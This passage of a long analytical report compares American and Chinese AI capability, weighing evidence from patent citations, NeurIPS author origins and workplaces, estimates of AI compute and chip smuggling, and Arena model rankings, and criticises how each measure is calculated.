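Comparing patents of the same age is fairer. Ten years after publication, 19% of American AI patents had no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Citation rules may account for part of this gap. American law requires applicants to disclose earlier work they know to be relevant, and inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, so American patents probably gain citations from the longer reference lists of other American patents. Stanford HAI also warns that patent standards differ between countries and that researchers dispute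 how well forward citations measure technological impact.

American patent filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American patents much less often. Among research papers, Chinese papers cite American papers more than the reverse. Ranking national capability on either pattern would be hard.

### Research that every country can use

Better data could fix many of these problems, but the benefits of a published paper would still spread to other countries. The transformer came from Google, for example, but DeepSeek and Alibaba build their models on it too. A citation from abroad is a sign that foreign researchers know the work and may be using it. The citations that remain after correcting for home bias are therefore the ones that best show a country's research helping its rivals.

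Countries do keep some advantage from research done at home. Researchers usually know more than they put in a paper, including what they tried without success, and their colleagues and students can ask them. But a country loses that advantage if they move abroad. Turning an idea into a frontier model also takes engineers, chips and money, which citation counts do not measure.

A company's paper count can be a poor guide to its ability to build AI models. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most AI papers from 2019 to 2024 leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It includes the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, which published 1,834 papers, more than Meta or Nvidia. Citations do distinguish State Grid, which averaged 10.4 per paper, from Meta, which averaged 112.2. But a company that publishes little gets little credit from citations, however good its models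 are.

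## Where AI researchers train and work

Engineers can build strong models without publishing how they did it, so some analysts count a country's researchers instead of its papers. Most talent studies still begin with papers, though.

Analysts sample authors at a selective conference, nearly always NeurIPS, and look up where each one earned an undergraduate degree (the usual proxy for country of origin), went to graduate school and works now. Comparing these records shows which countries train researchers and which employ them.

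The think tank MacroPolo (2019) tried this method on the 2018 NeurIPS conference and later repeated it for 2019 and 2022. It describes the authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, because NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. That description is loose because the acceptance rate covers only submitted papers, and many researchers never submit any.

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continues the series. The table combines its 2025 results with MacroPolo's earlier ones, mostly as Sheehan and Zhuang report them. The American first-degree share for 2022 comes from WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*

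| Conference | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Works in China | Works in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 47% | about 18% | 28% | 42% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

China led in all three years when authors were counted by the country of their first degree. When they were counted by where they worked, the United States had more than five times as many as China in 2019, and China moved ahead only between 2022 and 2025. Either country could therefore rank first in 2019, depending on how the same 675 people were counted.

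Counting AI researchers by where they work better indicates what a country can build now, because they contribute to the laboratory that employs them. Their origin is more useful for estimating how many researchers a country could keep or win back later.

### Why China's share grew

China's share of authors' workplaces rose both because more authors took first degrees there and because more of those graduates stayed. The Carnegie Endowment puts the share of authors with first degrees from China at 46% in 2022 and 57% in 2025, and the share of those graduates who work in China at 57% and 69%. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all authors who took first degrees in China and work there, about 26% in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Either change alone would have raised the figure to about 32%, so the two contributed about equally.

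The study suggests more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students as likely reasons for the higher retention. China still keeps a smaller share of its graduates than the United States (89%) or South Korea (77%), but a larger share than Europe (60%).

The study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures seem to cover moves over whole careers, including those of people who left China twenty years ago, rather than only moves in 2025. They almost exactly match the difference between the number of sampled authors who work in each country and the number who earned their first degrees there.

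The number of researchers working in the United States can grow while their share falls. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, by Carnegie's count. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors working in the United States rose by at least 60% even though the American share fell, and the number in China more than tripled.

The 2025 figures are also not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. MacroPolo sampled papers at random, while the new study covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that the authors' career histories came from OpenReview, the site that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter the details themselves. If students complete their profiles more often than company staff, the sample underrepresents people at companies,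 and probably Americans.

Google ranked first among institutions in 2022, but Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST took the top three places in the 2025 sample. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites another count of the same conference, by AI World, in which Google came second. The two counts may define affiliation differently, so this is only weak evidence of a bias.

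Carnegie's figures for 2022 also differ from those in the table, with 46% of authors working in the United States instead of 42%. That gap is a reason to distrust small changes, but the shift in workplaces since 2022 is much larger.

### What happened to the 2019 group

The studies above compare different people in different years. To find out whether researchers already in the United States were leaving, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample, which covered the 675 researchers who wrote 175 papers chosen at random from 1,428. Of these researchers, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at American institutions.

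By 2025, 87 of the 100 researchers were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Many had moved from universities to companies, where they may publish less and so be missing from later conference samples.

This retention rate is close to the roughly 90% that Sheehan and Zhuang give for Chinese doctoral graduates in the past. With only 100 people in the sample, the true rate for the whole group could reasonably be from 79% to 92%, which is still high. Because the count goes by employers' headquarters, the 87 could include someone who moved to an American company's office in China.

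This finding and Carnegie's 69% cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already gone to the United States, most of whom stayed. Carnegie's figure covers everyone in its sample with a Chinese first degree, most of whom now work in China. American institutions can keep their existing staff for years while attracting a smaller share of each new generation.

A count of returnees also gives equal weight to people with very different effects. Among the ten returnees, Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, another founded a start-up, two took senior roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

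### First authors are papers under another name

In March 2026 The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* (2026) reported that China had more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. An accompanying chart of "top AI researchers" reportedly shows 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces the chart and states that it counts first authors of NeurIPS papers by where they work.

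This count credits each paper entirely to the first author's country, and someone who is first author of two papers may count twice. The ratio of China to the United States is 1.19, almost the same as the 1.21 in Carnegie's count of people. The similarity makes the ranking more credible, but the two counts are not independent because they cover the same conference.

The totals also grow with the conference. NeurIPS accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so a country with a constant share would appear to have more than tripled its number of top researchers. First authors in machine learning are often doctoral students, so the chart is probably better at showing where people learn to do research than where they build commercial models.

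The Economist also counted researchers by origin. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of those presenting in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. Carnegie's figure for first degrees is somewhat higher, at 57%, perhaps because its sample includes co-authors or because of who completes a profile.

Other head counts differ far more, because they define an AI researcher differently. The claim about active researchers rests on data from the company Digital Science, which counted 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article. Zeki counts about 220,500 in the United States alone, and BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow’s AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) counts 488,000 American AI workers. A Chinese total from one of these sources is therefore not comparable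 with an American total from another.

### The reported 89% fall in migration to the United States

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Lynch describes the same finding as a fall in the number of scholars moving there. Both descriptions suggest that the figure counts arrivals.

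The only migration chart in the chapter shows net flow (arrivals minus departures). The American figure peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% refers to this series, the 2017 figure was about 236, and net flow rose for several years before falling.

A modest fall in arrivals can cause a much steeper fall in net flow. Suppose 1,236 people arrive each month and 1,000 leave, for a net flow of 236. If arrivals fall 17% to 1,026 and departures stay the same, net flow falls 89% to 26. The same drop in net flow could also happen with no change in arrivals if more people left.

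Migration is still adding researchers to the United States, but more slowly than before. The chart gives a 12-month average, so 26 is probably people per month, or about 310 a year, compared with about 3,900 a year at the peak. That would add slightly to the 220,500 already there. The slowdown matters if it lasts, but the United States still had the largest net gain of the 21 countries covered, five times that of the United Kingdom in second place.

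China is not among the 21 countries. Stanford HAI explains in its appendix that Zeki tracks 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to research, data collections or new models. It does not explain whether someone who moves from Beijing to Boston counts as an arrival or simply appears in the data. This is a serious gap in any measure of migration to the United States, because so many NeurIPS authors have first degrees from Chinese universities. The series also can't show whether China is attracting researchers from the United States.

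Zeki also assumes that people stay in their last known place until their profiles show a move. People often update their profiles months after moving, so recent moves in both directions are missing. This probably pushes the latest net flows towards zero and makes the 80% fall in one year the least reliable part of the claim. Later editions may revise that figure.

Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) used an earlier version of the data to predict that in 2025 India would become a consumer of top AI talent rather than a provider, and that the United States would no longer be the destination of choice. Stanford HAI's chart for that year instead shows India with the largest net outflow of any country, at 16.9, and the United States with a large net gain.

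BCG's broader count of the AI workforce is less alarming. BCG estimates a net inflow of 32,000 foreign workers to the United States over three years, about 7% of the total. It does not expect new immigration policies to damage this workforce much in the near future, but thinks they could affect the much smaller group of top researchers who have long come to American universities.

### The people behind DeepSeek

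Conference samples mix people who train frontier models with people who work on different problems. Tracing the researchers named on a developer's own papers is more direct. Johnston and Zegart did this in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025) for the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers.

A study published by the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research centre, could trace the careers of 201 researchers. According to Hoover's summary, 171 of them were at Chinese institutions and 15 had American employers. Only 49 had ever held a research position in the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there.

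In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers that added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models. The number of authors had grown to 356, of whom 271 had known affiliations. Of those 271, 145 (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China. A core group of 31 people appears on all seven papers, and ten of them had also never had an affiliation outside China.

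Johnston and Zegart conclude that China now trains frontier researchers who never pass through the United States, and the figures support this. They add that most of their findings have become more pronounced since 2025, but the researchers they studied have become slightly more international. The proportion who had never left China was 55.2% a year earlier, and the proportion who had ever had an American affiliation rose from 24% to about 30%. Neither change is certain, because Johnston and Zegart applied a stricter rule for including authors in 2026.

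American training still seems to matter. The 80 people with an American affiliation average 4,108 citations, the most of any group in the study, and most of them now work in China. Their average may be high because American laboratories trained them well, or because they were already strong enough to get places there.

The median citation count among DeepSeek authors also rose after the company's success, from 249 in the first study to 681 in the second. Johnston and Zegart attribute the increase partly to how quickly other researchers took up the company's 2025 work. Many of these citations therefore came too late to help predict DeepSeek's rise.

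The Economist did a similar analysis of OpenAI and found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 have at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网. At NeurIPS in 2022, 38% of authors at American institutions had first degrees from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA, and Carnegie reports that this share had risen another four points by 2025. Conference data would therefore have been a poor guide to OpenAI's staff, unless the count of GPT-5 contributors missed many people's degrees. Half of the first staff at Meta's superintelligence laboratory were Chinese, according to a leaked list, so data from one company cannot represent the others.

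### What talent data can predict

Talent data seem most useful for showing which countries have enough researchers to staff a frontier laboratory. DeepSeek's seven papers name 356 people. If Carnegie's sample is representative, about 10,500 NeurIPS 2025 authors work in China and 8,700 in the United States. Both countries have far more researchers than one laboratory needs, so China's lead of 1,800 authors is little help in predicting which will have the better model. A shortage of researchers is more likely to limit a small country.

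It is harder to say whether the numbers predict which country will lead. The United States employed most of the 2019 authors and then made the strongest models in the following years, but chips and money could explain that equally well, as with top-cited papers.

The crossover in workplaces since 2022 offers a better test. Many of the students who published in 2025 will be experienced researchers by about 2030. If where they work determines who leads, Chinese developers should pull ahead around then, provided the students stay in China and have enough computing power.

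## Who owns and uses AI computing power

AI developers need computing power, or compute, to test training methods, train the finished model, and serve its users. A developer with more chips can train a larger model, or the same model in less time. The compute used to train leading language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI's total compute supply has grown about fourfold a year.

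Rivals also benefit less from a country's chips than from its published papers, unless the country sells or rents out the chips, because two laboratories cannot use the same chip at the same time.

### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

A country's total computing power depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. Counts by location and by owner can differ widely. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies with Swiss headquarters to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one position on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies have one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing.

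The user of a chip can be several steps away from its owner. Epoch AI's survey of computing clusters includes a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle was expected to lease and pass on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. This does not affect a national ranking, because all three companies are American, but a similar arrangement would affect the ranking for a campus planned in Abu Dhabi. The survey lists that campus at five gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI very roughly converts to 20 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Counting by location would place the United Arab Emirates among the leading AI powers, even though American companies, including OpenAI, are meant to use much of the campus.

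A country's use of AI computing power is a closer measure of its frontier capability than the location or ownership of the hardware. But use is the hardest of the three to observe, because cloud companies seldom reveal how much each customer rents, so most estimates cover location or ownership.

Estimates of AI computing power usually use the same unit, the H100-equivalent, which is based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of low-precision (8-bit) operations the chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

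ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but warns that peak speed is an incomplete measure. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented. The unit therefore probably somewhat overstates how well Chinese chips perform in practice.

### How Epoch AI estimates national shares

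Epoch AI has estimated national shares in three ways, and its figures for China range from 5% to 15%.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, comes from customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that researchers can track exports from Taiwan because factories there package nearly all advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78%. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so the average AI chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

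Customs records are hard to use for tracking chips because many chips cross borders inside other products. *How does semiconductor trade work*, from the American think tank AEI, estimates that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds. The country reported importing only $40 billion of chips in 2023, about 3% of world imports, and its factories make about 10% of the world's chips, which leaves about half of its consumption unexplained. Anyone tracing AI chips therefore has to follow complete servers as well as bare chips.

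Epoch AI's ownership estimate starts from the sales of Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and the makers of Google's and Amazon's own chips. Epoch's researchers divide those sales among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. They assign China the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export controls, and nearly all of Huawei's chips. Many of these inputs are uncertain, so the researchers run a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each one, and they publish the median result.

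Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Google owned about 25%, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The cluster survey gives the highest figure for China. In May 2025 it put 15% of cluster performance in China and about three quarters in the United States. Epoch AI compiled the survey by searching public reports for large groups of connected AI chips and recording each one's location, owner, chips and the certainty of the evidence. Where a source gave only a site's electricity supply, the researchers estimated the number of chips from it. For a planned site near Atlanta, they estimated 300,000 chips from a supply of 700 megawatts.

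The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese data in this survey are lower-bound estimates, because coverage is limited and China reveals little. China's *share* was not necessarily above 15%, however, since the survey also missed clusters in other countries. A newer survey of individual sites had the same limits. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that this newer survey covered more than 60 very large data centres in July 2026, some still under construction, with about 27% of the world's compute. Three of the top 60 were in China.

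Comparing countries by the power capacity of their data centres gives yet another result. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked individual buildings and estimate that China has over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. Adding their totals for other regions gives China about 22% of the world's capacity and the United States about half. China's share of AI compute should be lower, because these figures include data centres full of ordinary servers and less efficient chips do less work per gigawatt. Everlyn and colleagues report that previous estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of 15.

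### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought many in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made this estimate from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up the chips in cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of that total, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators find between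 10% and 80% of the trade, with about 25% as the middle guess. The median estimate from the export side is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells a year, which ranges from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave a median estimate of 700,000.

The two results agree quite well, but this is weaker support than it seems, because both ranges are wide and some of the same press reports went into both. The detection rate is also partly based on rates for other crimes, such as tax evasion.

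Trade statistics provide a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese customs officers have little reason to hide these goods, because selling the restricted chips is legal in China.

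Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found a larger mismatch, with China reporting 75 times as much server value imported from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap may arise because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in the Chinese data and as a sale to Malaysia in the Taiwanese data. The records also include ordinary servers, but servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical only of AI servers.

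Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio of chips to power, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. The SemiAnalysis figure presumably includes another year of smuggling, though.

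C4ADS (2026), an American research group, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases show that the trade reaches institutions with government ties, but they reveal very little about its total size.

### Adding up China's share

Smuggling accounts for most of the difference between the ownership estimate and the customs estimate. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so a Chinese share of just over 5% is roughly 1.1 million. Smuggled chips do not change the world total, because it already includes their original sale to another buyer.

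| Chips held in China at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Without smuggled chips | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| With the low estimate of smuggling (290,000) | 1.4 million | 7% |
| With the median estimate (660,000) | 1.8 million | 9% |
| With the high estimate (1.6 million) | 2.7 million | 14% |

The median case is within one percentage point of the 10% estimated from customs records. It is unclear how much of the smuggling the customs estimate includes, but Chinese import records should contain a good part of it. The customs estimate also runs to mid-2026, so the two match only if China also received about a tenth of the chips shipped in the first half of 2026. That seems possible, since Nanos and colleagues find that the average price of the Southeast Asian servers jumped in 2026.

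The 15% figure from May 2025 is harder to explain. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so about 70% of the chips in use are less than a year old. A country's share can fall quickly if it stops buying, and Epoch AI reports that China's has been falling.

But the different dates do not fully explain the discrepancy. If the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in May 2025, a 15% share would be 1.5 million, and China would have added only about 300,000 from all sources by the end of the year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling alone brought in about 480,000 during 2025, and Huawei was producing chips throughout. The survey probably overstated China's share, most likely because it missed a larger proportion of American computing power than of Chinese.

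The American figures, 72% by customs records and 71% by ownership, are close only by coincidence. The ownership figure covers just five companies and leaves out others with large stocks of chips, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. It also includes chips that the five keep in other countries.

One large stock of chips is hard to assign to a country. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to allow them onto the mainland. Trade data usually list Hong Kong separately from the mainland. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so counting these chips would add about a third to the Chinese total at the end of 2025.

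### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them if it rents them from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. None of the estimates above counts those chips towards China's total.

American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) argues that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much compute China makes and buys, but not how much it rents, because cloud companies do not publish the figure. Renting could raise China's share substantially. For example, if Chinese companies had rented a hypothetical one million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2025, their share of the world's compute would have been 14% by use instead of 9%.

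Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These reactions suggest that Chinese companies were renting substantial capacity. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

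### What Huawei can supply

If China loses access to foreign chips, it will depend mainly on Huawei, its leading AI chip designer. In the year before April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute in China, but mainly because official Nvidia exports had stopped.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, explain that Huawei makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful, so the two shortfalls multiply. The share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Export controls on chipmaking equipment also raise China's cost of mass-producing chips.

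Companies other than Nvidia and Huawei also supply chips, so Huawei's share of world output must be below 4% too. China needed foreign chips to reach 10% of the world's compute, and it could not hold that share on Huawei's output alone.

Huawei has put off selling AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's flagship data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

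### Most AI compute is outside the frontier laboratories

A national total also includes a lot of compute that isn't used to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It describes this estimate as more tentative than its usual work.

OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which gives the 1.7 million H100-equivalents already mentioned. Chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were running. OpenAI's share of the running chips was therefore between 10% and 15%. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, models for images, biology and robotics, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements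 on Facebook and Instagram.

OpenAI alone had about as much compute as all the companies in China combined, even with the median estimate of smuggling added to the Chinese total. Chinese developers also have to share their compute, and Everlyn and colleagues report that the largest Chinese user leases about a fifth of the country's data centre capacity. If that user also had a fifth of the country's AI chips, it would have had about 350,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of OpenAI's supply.

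The computing power of a country's best-equipped developer is probably a better guide to its frontier capability than the national total. A country could have many chips and still be unable to train a leading model if no company had enough of them.

### Training compute and capability

Epoch AI also publishes data on individual models, which allow a more direct test of the link between compute and capability. It estimates the number of operations used to train each model, in FLOP, and scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

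| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
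| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and scores 2.4 points higher, though the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. The best score rose by about ten points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the gap equals about three months of progress. The compute estimate for Grok 4 could be badly wrong, but even if it were five times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about 24 times as much compute as Kimi.

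Training methods improve quickly, which helps developers that release models later. Kimi, released 32 months after GPT-4, scored 19 points higher with a fifth of the compute. But the four months between Grok 4 and Kimi probably made little difference, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came out 16 days after Grok 4 and matches Kimi's score with nearly the same compute.

The kind of training seems to have mattered more than the amount of compute. DeepSeek-R1 came out a month before Grok 3 and scored about the same with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published its method, so other developers could use it too.

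Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also make a model appear to have needed little compute, because its training figure excludes the compute used to develop the stronger model. If a Chinese model was trained partly on the outputs of American models, its FLOP figure understates the compute behind its abilities.

Grok 4 is also a poor example of what more training compute can achieve. GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth of the compute, though both compute estimates are speculative. Comparing GPT-5 with Kimi would give a compute ratio of 16 and a score gap of five points. Training compute is therefore a poor predictor of which of two models is better, at least when different companies made them using different methods.

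Compute may still help decide who reaches a new level first. The FLOP figures leave out experiments, including failed ones, which the first developer to find a method has to run. Developers that follow can skip many of them because they know that the method works and often roughly how. Abundant compute would then matter most at the frontier and much less a few months behind it, which fits the small gaps in the table. It could also explain why only American models led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025, but American money and researchers could explain that just as well.

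American policy may soon provide a better test. If compute determines how fast AI developers progress, Chinese developers should fall further behind as they lose access to foreign chips. But other things are changing too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved against distillation at the same time as smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from losing the chips.

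## Rankings of released models

Analysts can count and test the models that companies have already released, as well as measure the researchers and chips that go into future ones. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. It used a copy of Epoch AI's list made on 12 February 2026. The list's total for 2025 has since risen from 95 models to 102, so the national counts may have changed slightly.

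The list of notable models gives a model that led the world for a year the same weight as one that led on a single benchmark for a week. The number of notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, even though the best models improved enormously. One company can also make up most of a country's total, as LG's research laboratory did with four of South Korea's five models.

### How a model gets on the list

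Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations or more than a million monthly users. The threshold for training cost is $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. A model can qualify for advancing the state of the art if it was the best in the world at some task of genuine interest. Epoch AI's staff can also add models they judge equally notable.

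The citation criterion matters mostly for older models, because few papers reach 5,000 citations within a year. (Epoch AI still gives the threshold as 1,000 on the database's public page.) But citations can also help a model qualify as the best at a task. The usual evidence for that is a top score on a recognised benchmark, and a benchmark can be recognised for having 100 citations, being published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue, or having ten submissions from at least three research groups. A benchmark that researchers in one country cite heavily could therefore help that country's models onto the list.

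Epoch AI's staff find models by following the main laboratories and the news, and by running weekly Google searches. They usually add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. They probably miss more Chinese models than American ones, since more Chinese releases get their first coverage in Chinese.

### What the 2.7% gap means

The best-known comparison of American and Chinese models is Stanford HAI's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. Lynch reported it under the heading "The Lead Evaporates". The figure comes from Arena, a website where users enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

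Stanford HAI gives the ratings in its chapter on technical performance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. In a chess-style system the difference between two ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ gives the chance that a user prefers model A:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

For a difference of 39 points the result is 0.556. Leaving ties aside, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

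Stanford HAI got 2.7% by dividing the 39-point gap by a rating of 1,464. That percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, users' preferences would be the same but the gap would become 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would become 8.4%. The choice of denominator is also arbitrary. The chapter gives the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download) as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because one calculation divides by the higher rating and the other by the lower.

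Readers have taken the figure for a difference in performance. The Next Web (2026) put the United States' lead in model performance at less than three percentage points, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks in 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in test scores, so they cannot be compared with the newer figure, which is a ratio of Arena ratings.

A preference of 56% is still a small lead, and the claim that the two countries' models are close on Arena is correct. The claim that they have swapped places at the top several times is less certain. According to one passage of the chapter, DeepSeek briefly overtook the best American models in February 2025, but another puts DeepSeek-R1 five points behind OpenAI's o1. Five points corresponds to a preference of about 51%, which is effectively a tie.

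Arena measures which answers users prefer, and these may not be the correct ones. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, found that the order, length and style of answers can affect votes. The ratings behind the 2.7% come from a version of the leaderboard that adjusts for style, which should reduce some of these effects. Singh and colleagues also argued that some developers could test several private variants of a model before publishing one, and that developers with more Arena data could tune their models to Arena.

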